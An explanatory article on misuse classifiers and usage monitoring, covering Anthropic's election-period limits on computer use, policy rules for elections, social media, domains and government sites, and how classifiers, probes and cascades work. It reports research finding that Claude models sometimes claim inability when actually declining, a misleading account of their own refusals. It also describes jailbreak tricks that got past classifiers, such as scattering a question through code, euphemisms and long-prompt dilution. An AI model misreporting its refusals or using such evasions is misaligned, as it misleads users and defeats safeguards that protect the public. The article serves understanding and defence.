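# Misuse classifiers and usage monitoring: keeping AI models away from election abuse, social media posting, domain registration and government sites

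## What Anthropic restricted in October 2024, and why

Developers of AI models use misuse classifiers and usage monitoring to limit what people do with the models after release. A misuse classifier is a program that scores text or actions for signs of prohibited use. It is usually a smaller model or a reading of the main model's internal state. Usage monitoring means reviewing conversations and accounts for patterns of misuse, usually after the fact. Much of the published research on both concerns weapons, but developers also use them against more ordinary abuses, such as election manipulation, automated social media posting, registering web domains for deceptive sites, and misusing government websites.

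On October 22, 2024, two weeks before the US general election of November 5, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, limited what the model would do with that skill in relation to elections, social media posting, domain registration and government sites.

### How a model operates a computer

Computer use is a model's ability to operate a computer by reading the screen, moving the cursor and typing. Previously, developers had mostly built a special tool for each task, such as a search or calendar tool. Anthropic said in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) that it was instead teaching the model general computer skills so that it could use ordinary software made for people. For example, if asked to fill out a form with data from the user's computer and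 the web, the model would check a spreadsheet, open a browser, go to the right page and type in the entries.

Computer use runs as a loop. A customer's program sends the model an instruction and a screenshot. The model works out how many pixels across and down the cursor has to move, then returns a command to click there or type some text. The program carries out the command and sends back the result, often a new screenshot, and the process repeats until the model stops requesting actions. Anthropic's *Computer use (beta)*, the developer documentation from the launch period, calls this the "agent loop". The model never connects directly to the computer, which belongs to the customer. The instructions, screenshots and proposed actions pass through Anthropic's servers, so any safeguard on Anthropic's side has to work from them.

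According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, the company trained Claude on a few pieces of simple software, such as a calculator and a text editor, and kept it off the internet for safety reasons. The skill carried over to other programs faster than the researchers had expected. Claude could therefore try to use a social network or a domain registrar without being trained to do so.

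The model was not yet very good at using a computer. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks on a real operating system, it completed 14.9% of tasks when working from screenshots alone, compared with 7.7% for the next-best system and roughly 70 to 75% for people. Anthropic reported 22.0% when the model was allowed more steps. It had trouble scrolling and dragging, and during one recorded demonstration it stopped working on a coding task and started looking at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

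### The measures and the reasons for them

For the election period, Anthropic monitored requests for election-related activity and built systems for "nudging" Claude away from generating and posting content on social media, registering web domains, and interacting with government websites. Its list began with the word "like", so these were examples and there may have been others. Fanatical Futurist's *Anthropic's new AI model can see your screen and control your PC* (2024), a repost of TechCrunch's coverage, attributes the nudging to classifiers and adds account creation to the list.

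The developer documentation was a little more specific about social media. Anthropic wrote that Claude would visit websites, but that it was limiting Claude's ability to create accounts, generate or share content, or otherwise impersonate people on social platforms, and that it might change this later. Two years on, *Computer use tool*, the current documentation, lists the limit in nearly the same words, without the remark about a later change. Neither version's list of limitations mentions domain registration or government websites, so it is unclear whether the nudges in those two areas outlasted the 2024 election.

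Anthropic did not explain each restriction individually. The restricted activities are plausibly the steps of an influence operation, a coordinated and deceptive effort to shift public opinion, for example through fake people or fake news sites. Fake people need accounts and posts, and a fake news site needs a domain. Voters register and look up polling places on government websites, so automated meddling there could do a different kind of damage. The company's usage policy already prohibited campaigning and election misinformation, as Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) had set out two weeks before the launch. Computer use let the model carry out such activities as well as write about them.

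Anthropic argued that computer use mainly makes it easier for a model to apply the cognitive skills it already has, and does little to increase those skills. Claude could already write a misleading post in 2024, and computer use meant it could also, at least in principle, open the site and publish it. The company therefore focused on present-day harms, and its launch announcement named spam, misinformation and fraud. Anthropic handles catastrophic risks separately under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which assigns models to AI Safety Levels and requires stronger protections at higher levels. The company tested the new model and left it at Level 2, which required no safeguards beyond those already in place.

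Anthropic also judged that the tool was not advanced enough, and could not operate at a large enough scale, to raise the risk above that of existing capabilities. It therefore concluded that learning to manage computer use on a weaker model was better than first adding it to a later model that might reach a dangerous level.

If the tool did not raise the risk, it is not obvious why it needed special limits. Part of the reason seems to be appearances. Anthropic said it was on high alert for misuse that "could be perceived as undermining public trust in electoral processes", and a single widely shared incident in the last days of a campaign could be seen that way even if it changed no votes. The limits also let Anthropic start learning how to supervise a new capability.

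The claim about scale has become outdated much faster than the rest. In August 2026 Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified, and the best system of any kind reached 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the benchmark team's official results. The tasks have changed somewhat since 2024, as XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) explains, but the changes don't account for a rise from about 15% to above the human range. The newest scores come from a harder series of tests. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 89.3% for the company's current model on version 2.1, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. Any protection that the model's clumsiness provided in 2024 is gone, so preventing misuse now depends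 more on the safeguards.

### Restricting a use and removing an ability

The current version of Anthropic's tool offers 17 commands, with names such as "left_click", "type", "scroll" and "screenshot", and none is specific to a website. The model fills in a domain registrar's order page the same way as an online shop's checkout page: it clicks on a box for a name, address or card number, types a string, moves to the next box and finally clicks the button at the bottom. Anthropic has no "register a domain" command to delete, and removing clicking and typing would also stop the model from shopping.

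The two cases differ in context, which includes the words on the screen, the user's request, and the purpose behind it. Even knowing the website helps little, because a bakery that wants an address for its new site and an operator setting up a fake local newspaper may fill in identical forms at the same registrar. A developer that wants to stop the operator and serve the bakery has to judge what each is using the model for, and it will sometimes be wrong.

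Removing an ability would mean changing the model itself. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a way to remove knowledge. They trained models of up to 5 billion parameters so that material on a subject such as virology collected in a separate module. When they deleted the module, the model performed on that subject about as if it had never trained on it. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, said in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it had not applied the method to any production model and that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate. Clicking and typing seem to be an extreme case of this.

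Some press coverage described restricted abilities as if Anthropic had removed them. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Can Control Your Computer* (Jackson, 2024), published by TechRepublic, said the model was "unable to post on social media or interact with government websites". Anthropic had written of nudging the model away from such activities, which implies that the model might still do them. *Claude Controls Computers*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, was closer to Anthropic's description, saying that Anthropic restricts account creation and posting and may lift the restriction.

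Users can easily mistake a model's refusal for an inability, partly because the models make the same mistake. In February 2025 research listed on the *Alignment Science Blog*, Anthropic researchers found that Claude models sometimes claim to be unable to do a harmful version of a task they can otherwise perform, when they are in fact declining. A user who reads "I can't post to social media" therefore learns little more than that the model declined on that occasion.

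Outsiders had little other information. The entry *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)* in the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of AI agents, lists the model's controls and guardrails as "Unknown". Anthropic's announcement named the activities it discouraged but did not explain what a nudge consisted of or how often one failed.

Because the skill stays in the model, someone may find a way to use it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as a request that passes off a network of fake accounts as a software test. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on many prohibited requests. Developers use red-teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission, to find such weaknesses before others do.

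### Scores, errors and the ladder of responses

A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the system acts on requests that score above a threshold the developer chooses. A false positive is a harmless request that the system flags or blocks, such as a civics teacher's question about how voter registration works. A false negative is a prohibited request that gets through. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also flags more harmless requests, and raising it does the reverse. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error, but with any given classifier the developer has to accept more of one to get less of the other.

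The consequences of the choice depend heavily on the base rate, the share of all requests that are prohibited. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are prohibited, and a classifier catches 95 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. That 1% is about 10,000 harmless requests, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, and if the developer banned every flagged user, almost everyone banned would be innocent.

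For this reason, the response matters as much as the detection. Developers can monitor, steer, block or ban, roughly in order of severity.

Monitoring is the mildest measure. The model answers as usual, and the developer records or reviews the exchange. Anthropic said in October 2024 that this was its measure for election-related requests, and it later described a technique for summarizing computer-use activity so that reviewers could handle the volume. A user who is wrongly flagged loses some privacy and usually nothing else.

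Steering means changing the model's instructions during a conversation so that it declines or redirects a task. The nudges of 2024 are examples, as are the "prompt modifications" that Anthropic listed that month among the election safeguards on its own chat website. Steering is also documented as a defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an image to hijack the model. When a customer uses the computer use tools, Anthropic runs classifiers over the returned screenshots. If a result is suspicious, Anthropic steers the model to check whether an instruction came from the user before acting on it. This is the same type of intervention as the election measures, although it protects the user from a third party rather than guarding against misuse by the user.

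Some systems now have a milder option than blocking a request or an answer outright. With Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic automatically sends many flagged queries about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models, so the user still gets an answer. The company does not describe doing this for elections or social media.

Enforcement is at the top. It is action against an account rather than a single request, and can be a warning, a limit, a suspension or a ban. Anthropic said before the election that it suspended accounts "in some extreme cases", and its *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024), published that December, reported warnings and, for some repeat violators, bans. Waiting for repetition is sensible because, given the arithmetic above, one flag is weak evidence about a person. Several flags on the same account, read by a human reviewer, are considerably stronger evidence.

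## What the rules forbid in each of the four areas

A classifier can only check for misuse that someone has defined. For Claude, the definitions are in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on November 12, 2026. It applies to everyone who sends input to Anthropic's models, including people using the apps, businesses building products on Claude, and those businesses' customers. Anthropic may agree on different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate.

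The same rules apply to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Anthropic holds users responsible for what their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. Someone whose agent posts 500 fake reviews breaks the same rule as someone who copies them from a chat window and posts them by hand.

Anthropic regulates how people use Claude and does not exclude any industry, so a political consultancy or a company that trades in domain names can be a customer. It prohibits particular acts in each of the four areas, most of them dishonest, but does not ban any area entirely. The company also warns that an automated block does not by itself mean a user has violated the policy, so a classifier can block a use that the written rules allow.

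### Elections

Most political use of Claude is ordinary. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations on Anthropic's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. People followed the news, researched policy for work or study, and looked up candidates. Campaign staff also have ordinary uses for Claude, such as drafting a speech or a letter to donors. The feared abuses include invented voters who praise a candidate, fabricated statements attributed to an opponent, and messages that give the wrong election date.

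The elections section of Anthropic's policy, "Do Not Undermine Democratic Processes", bars users from sending automated calls or messages to voters or officials at scale while hiding that a machine produced them. Users may not create content or run accounts that falsely appear to come from a real candidate, election authority, campaign or news outlet. The section also prohibits false or misleading information about candidates, parties, policies or voting procedures, attempts to keep people from voting through deception or intimidation, and disruption of voting, vote counting and certification.

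Nearly all of these rules forbid uses because they deceive or intimidate people. A campaign manager may ask Claude for fifty versions of a letter to voters and send them in the candidate's name, but sending the same letters under the names of fifty invented neighbors would break the rules.

The clause on misleading information is probably the hardest to apply, because campaigns often exaggerate. An advertisement might claim that an opponent "voted to cut school funding" based on one vote on a large budget, and reasonable people would disagree about whether that is misleading. The clause doesn't define when exaggeration becomes misleading, so whoever builds the classifier has to decide.

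### From banning campaigning to banning deception

Two years earlier, the campaign manager could not have used Claude for the letters. In 2024 Anthropic prohibited political campaigning and lobbying outright, including promoting a candidate, party or issue, running targeted political campaigns, and soliciting votes or donations.

Anthropic dropped the blanket ban in the version that took effect on September 15, 2025. Anthropic's *Usage Policy update* explained that the company had adopted the ban because the risks of AI-generated content for democratic processes were unknown, and that users had found it an obstacle to policy research, civic education and political writing. The 2025 rules allowed honest campaign content but still prohibited personalized targeting of voters based on individual profiles or data. They also prohibited systematic vote solicitation that could undermine an election's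 integrity. By April 2026, Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* treated creating campaign content as a legitimate request.

The current version goes further by dropping the ban on personalized targeting, according to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026), which compared the old and new texts. Anthropic said in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that most of the changes were meant to clarify existing rules, but this one looks like a relaxation. On November 11, the rules forbade a campaign to have Claude write each voter a different letter based on age, occupation and party registration. They now appear to allow this if the letters are honest and the data was lawfully obtained.

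Other parts of Anthropic's policy still limit some targeting. They prohibit collecting or misusing private information without permission, and using biometric data such as facial images to infer someone's political opinions. A campaign could therefore work from a public voter roll, but not from leaked medical records.

Banning a topic makes a classifier easier to build, because the text alone often shows whether the rule applies. For example, the post "I'm a nurse in Ohio and I'm voting for her" is clearly campaign content, but nothing in it shows whether the nurse exists. A ban on campaigning covers the post either way. However, it also blocks real nurses and volunteers who want help with a leaflet, and they presumably far outnumber the people running influence operations. Nor does it cover deception on other subjects, such as a hundred fake customers recommending a mattress.

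A ban on deception targets the harm more directly and leaves honest campaigners alone. But it makes misuse harder to detect, since the evidence may lie outside the conversation, in who controls the accounts and how many there are. It can also miss harms that involve no lie. A campaign could use personalized targeting to send each group of voters a true message chosen to frighten them, and its opponents might never see the messages and so be unable to answer them. Anthropic still prohibits products that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behavior by impairing their decisions, but it is hard to say whether such messages would qualify.

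OpenAI's rules on campaigning depend partly on scale. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) prohibits creating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, including images and video. Campaigns may use its tools for "human-directed work" such as internal briefings, planning, everyday writing, translation and administration. OpenAI separately prohibits interfering in elections, discouraging people from voting, and deceiving people about the origin of AI-generated content.

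A campaign that generates 10,000 letters and signs them all truthfully seems to comply with Anthropic's rules but break OpenAI's. OpenAI may restrict volume partly because it is easier to measure than honesty, but its elections statement gives no threshold for "scaled" messaging. A careful operator could also hide the volume by spreading the work over many accounts.

OpenAI's formal policy is stricter than its elections statement. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, pointed out that the formal text bans "any use for ... political campaigning". Read literally, that would forbid a campaign volunteer from using a model to translate a leaflet, which is the kind of work OpenAI has said its usage policies allow. The elections statement is probably the better guide to what the company intends. A classifier built on the formal wording would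 flag a lot of work that OpenAI has publicly approved.

When someone asks OpenAI's system for an image that depicts election interference or might discourage voting, it produces a cartoon-like illustration instead of refusing or making a photorealistic one. A satirist still gets a picture, and other people are less likely to mistake it for evidence. OpenAI says its bans on interference also apply to cartoons.

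Google has been less specific about its generative models. According to Bernard, its elections statement mentions rules against deception in search and advertising and against election misinformation on YouTube, but no particular rules or guardrails to stop people from creating deceptive content with products such as Gemini, its AI assistant, or Veo, its video generator. Among smaller companies, Bernard found in June 2026 that the AI search company Perplexity prohibited use for political campaigns, much as Anthropic once did, and that Elon Musk's xAI had no clear election policies.

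### Social media posting

A museum might have Claude write and schedule a month of posts about its exhibitions, and a shop owner might use it to answer comments. Developers worry instead about users posting as people who do not exist. Sockpuppets are false identities whose operator pretends to be unconnected to them, and astroturfing is using such identities to imitate a grassroots movement.

The relevant rules are now in a new section of Anthropic's policy, "Do Not Engage in Deceptive Campaigns or Artificial Activity". In announcing it, Anthropic said that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The company already prohibited this, but the rules were scattered across its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The new section covers both political and commercial deception,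 so a classifier no longer has to determine whether fake accounts are promoting a politician or a product to identify which rule applies.

Under the new section, Anthropic prohibits fake personas and accounts that mislead people about where a message comes from, how widely people hold a view, or whether they are dealing with a human. Users may not hide who is paying for content meant to influence the public or decision-makers. The section also bans building, maintaining or selling tools for these purposes. A programmer who asks Claude for software to run a thousand sockpuppet accounts breaks the policy before posting anything. The request gives a classifier an earlier and sometimes clearer sign of misuse than the posts would.

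The museum's scheduled posts raise none of these problems, since readers know whose account they are reading. As Rijo noted, the 2025 version of Anthropic's rules classed automatically generated content published for external consumption as a high-risk use, which required human review and disclosure that AI was involved. The new version leaves it off the high-risk list. But if the shop owner lets an AI agent reply directly to customers, the agent must still disclose that it is not a person.

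Anthropic also prohibits circumventing the guardrails or terms of other platforms. If a social network forbids automated posting, using Claude to get around that limit can violate Anthropic's policy even when the posts are truthful and carry the owner's real name. Terms differ between platforms and change over time, so a classifier looking at a single post would have difficulty applying this rule.

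In guidance on agents that was online in December 2025, under the previous policy, Anthropic also told users not to have agents manage multiple accounts to evade detection or get around a platform's safeguards. The prohibited uses included artificial likes and comments, manipulation of online polls, and mass reporting of people or posts through abuse-reporting systems. An agent can do all of these without writing anything misleading. A classifier that reads only text would miss an agent that only clicks "like", which is one reason computer use also needs checks on actions.

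### Domain registration

People register domains for weddings, small businesses, school projects and political campaigns. Companies also buy misspellings of their own names so that nobody else can use them. The fear is that people will use domains for phishing, in which a fake site or message tricks people into giving up passwords or money, or to create false news outlets or election offices.

Anthropic's policy contains no general rule against registering domains. The closest rule is in the fraud section, where Anthropic prohibits phishing, including "websites or domains that mimic legitimate webpages". The older guidance for agents was worded more broadly. Anthropic listed creating websites or domains that mimic legitimate pages as a harm, without tying it to phishing. That wording might cover a company that buys a misspelled version of its own name, though it seems unlikely that Anthropic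 meant to forbid this.

A site can also deceive without imitating a particular organization. Anthropic's new section on deceptive campaigns prohibits fake media outlets and networks of sites that appear independent but secretly have a common source. It also prohibits a newer practice, planting content that misrepresents its origin, authorship or independence in order to manipulate search and AI answers. For example, a mattress company might set up ten review sites under different names, all recommending its product, so that a chatbot asked for the best mattress finds ten apparently independent sources that agree.

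These rules are difficult to apply at registration because the site usually does not exist yet. Sometimes the name reveals the plan, as when it differs from a bank's address by one letter. But the ten mattress sites might each have a harmless name, and someone would have to connect them to see the deception. Stopping a person at the registrar's order page therefore means acting on little evidence, but by the time the site has content, the domain is already in use.

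### Government websites

Ordinary uses of AI agents on government sites are among the most valuable, since many people find official forms confusing. Someone might ask an agent to find a polling place, renew a license or fill out an application for food assistance. Anthropic listed navigating government services among the common uses it observed. Possible abuses range from flooding an agency with bogus applications to breaking into a voter registration system.

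Anthropic's policy does not put government websites off-limits. It prohibits denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a site with traffic until it stops working, and unauthorized access to critical systems, including election systems. It also prohibits falsified government documents. In its older guidance for agents, Anthropic explicitly told users not to spam government services, emergency systems or crisis helplines. The current policy does not repeat that wording, but its general ban on spam covers much of the same conduct.

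Public comments on proposed regulations are a harder case because a real campaign and a fake one may look rather similar in the submissions an agency's website receives. Advocacy groups have long given their supporters a standard letter to sign and send to officials. Claude's help in writing such a letter does not seem to break any rule, even if large numbers of real supporters send it. But an agent that generates 20,000 differently worded comments and submits them under invented names violates the ban on fake personas, and probably the ban on automated messages that conceal their artificial origin.

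Anthropic places stricter requirements on government agencies than on benefit applicants, who can use Claude for help with a form. An agency that uses Claude to determine who is eligible for benefits, or how much they get, must have a qualified person review the recommendation and must tell the applicant that AI was involved. Where the law permits, the agency can skip the human review for decisions wholly in the applicant's favor, such as granting or continuing a benefit, but not for a partial approval or a reduced amount.

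The rules for taxes and legal filings are less clear. Anthropic counts preparing a tax return or a legal document for someone to sign or file as high-risk, so a business offering that service needs a qualified reviewer. This wording fits tax preparers and legal services much better than it fits people doing their own returns, and it is unclear whether Anthropic expects those people to find an accountant.

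### Limits built into Anthropic's agents

In addition to policies for users, a product can have limits on what its agent will do for anyone. Anthropic prohibits Claude in Chrome, its agent for the Chrome web browser, from making purchases, creating accounts or handling sensitive credit card or identity data, whatever permissions the user has given. The agent must also get explicit permission before entering potentially sensitive information into a website, granting authorizations or permanently deleting anything.

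These restrictions affect the four areas unevenly:

- **Domains.** The agent cannot complete an ordinary registration, because that is a purchase and often requires a new account. A bride buying an address for her wedding site runs into the same limit as a phisher.
- **Social media.** The agent cannot open accounts, which would hinder anyone building a network of sockpuppets. Neither the list of prohibited actions nor the list of actions that always need permission mentions posting from an account that already exists.
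- **Government sites.** The user has to create any account the site requires and may have to type in identity details by hand. The agent can help with the rest of the form, with permission for sensitive entries.
- **Elections.** Neither list mentions political content or election-related activity.

Entire categories of sites are also blocked, but none corresponds to any of the four areas. Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome safely* gives adult sites and known piracy sites as examples. The company's help pages are inconsistent about financial sites. According to the safety page, Claude asks permission before opening one, but a troubleshooting page lists banks, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges among the categories that may be blocked by default. Employers can add their own restrictions.

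How often the user has to approve an action depends on the mode. In Cowork, Anthropic's product for delegating office work to Claude, the browser agent's side panel defaults to "Automatically approve". In this mode, Claude screens its own actions instead of asking about each one. A user who wants to read every post before it goes out may need to change the setting.

Anthropic presents these limits mainly as protection for the user against hostile websites and expensive mistakes. A ban on purchases makes sense for that purpose whether or not the user is honest. The limits also hinder some people running influence operations, but only if they use this product and cannot do the blocked steps themselves. For example, someone can get around the restriction on creating accounts by opening twenty of them by hand.

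Other forms of computer use leave more of the precautions to the customer. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* describes a test version for paying subscribers, which Claude uses when it has no more direct tool for a task. Businesses and programmers can also build their own agents with the computer use tool. Anthropic advises them to limit internet access to a list of approved domains and to have a human confirm decisions with meaningful real-world consequences, much as it did in its launch documentation. These are recommendations, and a developer who wants to run fake accounts has no reason to follow them. Against that developer, Anthropic has to rely on its policy and on whatever classifiers and monitoring it runs on its own servers.

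Only the social media limits from the October 2024 nudges still appear in the developer documentation. No public document shows whether the nudges for domain registration and government websites are still in use. Anthropic has not announced that it withdrew them, and the current policy doesn't mention them or treat either activity as suspect in itself. If they still work as Anthropic first described them, they steer Claude away from tasks the written rules now plainly allow, such as registering a domain for a school project or renewing a driver's license.

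## How a classifier checks requests and answers in real time

Suppose a user tells a computer-use agent to register marlowcountyvotes.org and pay with a saved card, and the election office of Marlow County, an invented county, has a website at marlowcountyvotes.gov. The user could be planning a fake voter registration page that collects Social Security numbers. The same instruction could also come from a contractor whom the county hired to buy similar domain names before a scammer does, or from a volunteer who wants to publish a voting guide and hasn't noticed the resemblance.

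A classifier has to judge a request almost immediately, using only what passes through the developer's servers. Researchers have described in some detail how such classifiers work, but mostly for weapons and, more recently, cyberattacks. Anthropic built the best-documented designs, Constitutional Classifiers and their 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The published figures for both cover weapons-related requests or the classifiers' effect on general traffic. No developer appears to have published a version for domain registration, so applying these designs to the Marlow County request is a thought experiment.

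### From written rules to training examples

The process begins with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. In the full research paper of the same name, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) list explaining high-school chemistry among the harmless categories and purifying restricted chemicals among the harmful ones. They consider the harmless list essential for avoiding needless refusals.

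Sharma and colleagues then turned the rules into examples using a "helpful-only" language model, which Anthropic had trained to be useful but not to refuse, so it would write harmful requests and answers as well as harmless ones. They translated and paraphrased the examples, rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model invent new attacks. They also added harmless material from outside contractors. A classifier trained on this collection can learn to recognize a forbidden request in French or inside a role-play before anyone has tried it on the real system.

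Developers can later revise the rules and repeat the process. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting its biology constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier, which then intervened about 85% less often in the company's tests.

For the Marlow County request, a constitution might forbid registering a domain to pose as an election office, but allow registering one for the organization named in the domain. A model could write thousands of example requests of each kind, but most would probably mention the purpose, since the two kinds look identical without it. Whether a domain is harmful depends on facts that the request may leave out, whereas instructions for making mustard gas are dangerous no matter who asks for them.

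Researchers at Reflection AI, an AI developer, faced a similar problem when they labeled agent sessions for cyber misuse. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), they had a language model answer a fixed series of policy questions about each segment of a session. When an answer was uncertain, the procedure could follow both branches, and a segment got a label only if every branch led to the same verdict. The researchers left unlabeled segments out of both the training targets and the test scores. An unexplained request for marlowcountyvotes.org would probably stay unlabeled under this procedure, because one branch would treat the requester as a contractor and another as an impostor. High accuracy on such a test is therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier handles the most ambiguous cases.

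### Checking the request and then the answer

For the first practical version, Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The input classifier scores the whole request, and the system blocks it if the score is above the threshold. The researchers also trained this classifier to block attempts to agree on a code with the model, since a coded answer might get past the classifier that checks answers.

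A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the system stops the answer, and the user keeps only the text that has already appeared.

During training, the researchers compared the classifier's score after every token with the correct label for the complete answer. They gradually switched from the current score to the highest score so far. In live use, one high score is enough to end an answer. To set the thresholds, they tried many combinations and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives below fixed limits. Running Claude with both classifiers took an estimated 23.7% more computing power than running Claude alone.

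An input filter can stop a request before the model does any work on it. An output filter runs after the model has responded, so it can let through a safe response to a dangerous request. NVIDIA's page on Llama Guard 4, an open classifier from Meta, reports internal tests in which input filtering prevented more violations than output filtering but also caused more refusals.

For the Marlow County request, the input classifier receives the instruction and the domain name. If its training covered elections, it could detect that the name combines a county with the word "votes". It does not have the county's list of contractors, the ownership records for similar domains, or proof of who is typing.

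The output classifier has even less information, because a click on "Pay" looks the same at a registrar as at a shoe store. The most informative output is the domain name, when the agent types it. But an agent works in small steps, so the system has several chances to intervene. It can block the final click even after the agent has filled in the form, but it cannot undo a completed purchase.

### Judging the request and the answer together

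Checking requests and answers separately let some attacks through. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could scatter a forbidden question through a long piece of computer code, or have Claude refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings". The answer then looked harmless to a classifier that had not received the question.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which first scores the request alone, as before. While the model writes, the classifier scores the answer in batches of tokens, together with the request. It was more robust against jailbreaks than the older pair of classifiers but used about 50% more compute, largely because a model the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku now read the answers instead of a smaller classifier.

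An exchange classifier would help considerably with an agent, whose clicks are hard to interpret without the instruction and the screenshots. Suppose the user had asked Claude earlier in the conversation to write a page telling Marlow County voters to "confirm" their Social Security numbers. A classifier that sees the whole exchange could connect that page to the domain being bought, which it could not do from the click on "Pay" alone.

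Context can also clear an honest user. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says the checks on its Fable models cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and material from connected services such as a mailbox. If the contractor's mailbox contains an email from the county clerk ordering the purchase, a classifier could take it into account. But the classifier can't verify the email, and a scammer could write a convincing one in a minute. The fake voter page would also be missing from the context if the scammer had written it by hand or with another company's model.

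### Reading the model's internal state

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers at every token, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers as its input. The simplest type, a linear probe, calculates

p = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the list of activations at the current token, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results, and adds b to get a score z. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1 that the exchange is harmful. Training the probe means finding good values for w and b.

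Suppose a toy model has two activations, with w = (2, −1) and b = −3. When the agent opens the registrar's website, the activations might be (1.5, 1). The score is then 3 − 1 − 3 = −1, which gives a probability of about 0.27. When the agent types the domain name, the activations might be (2.5, 0.5), which gives a score of 1.5 and a probability of about 0.82.

A single token can score high by chance, so Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training. If the other 15 tokens each scored −1, the average would be about −0.84, which gives a probability of 0.30. In live use, they replaced this with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight and is easier to compute. Smoothing suits a long chemistry answer, where evidence of harm accumulates. A domain name is only a few tokens long, so a probe for domain registration might need less smoothing, unless the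 activations at later tokens also reflected the name.

Another difficulty is that harmful sessions often begin with harmless steps. Suppose two training examples both start with an agent opening a registrar's website, but only one goes on to build a fake election site. If the probe were trained to predict the final label at every token, it would learn to rate opening the registrar's website as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted each token's error in proportion to e^(z/τ), where z is the smoothed score and τ is a constant that they set to 1. Tokens with low scores then contribute little to the training error, so the probe can rate the opening step as harmless. A high score in a harmless conversation still carries a heavy penalty, which is appropriate because one flag can cut off the rest of the conversation.

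Probes take little extra computation because the main model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues illustrated this with Google's open Gemma 3 models. They calculated that a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier the size of the 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

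The probe also performed nearly as well as a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer small model, on a collection of weapons-related jailbreaks. The two made somewhat different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone.

Long inputs can defeat a simple probe. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that check requests to Google's Gemini for cyber misuse. A linear probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts, because a few suspicious tokens barely changed the average. A more elaborate probe that took the highest score from any ten-token stretch missed 3%. An agent that has spent an hour on ordinary office work before registering a domain would present much the same problem.

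In the Marlow County case, the activations might reflect that the name resembles an election office's address, even if nobody in the conversation mentions the resemblance. That could give a probe an advantage over a small classifier that reads only the text. But the main model computes its activations from the text and screenshots it receives, so they cannot show whether the county hired the user.

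### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger classifier

Developers can save more money with a cascade. A cheap first stage checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a stronger, more expensive second stage. Since a flag at the first stage leads to another check and not to a refusal, the developer can set that threshold low and accept many false positives. The average cost per exchange is

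C = c₁ + p × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the first and second stages and p is the share of exchanges that the first stage passes on.

Cunningham and colleagues began with a first-stage model that used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the average for both stages is 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43 units, of which the first stage uses about 77%. Running the second stage on every exchange would take more than twice as much compute.

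Cunningham and colleagues then used a probe as the first stage. The probe uses almost no compute and passed on about 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to around 0.055 units. This is roughly an eightfold reduction from the earlier cascade, which matches what they reported.

When the probe passes an exchange on, the system combines both scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier. If the probe gave the Marlow County exchange a score of 1.5 and the classifier gave it −2, the result would be −0.075, or a probability just under one half. The second stage can therefore clear an exchange that the first flagged. However, both stages work from the same conversation, and a larger classifier also lacks information about who owns the name.

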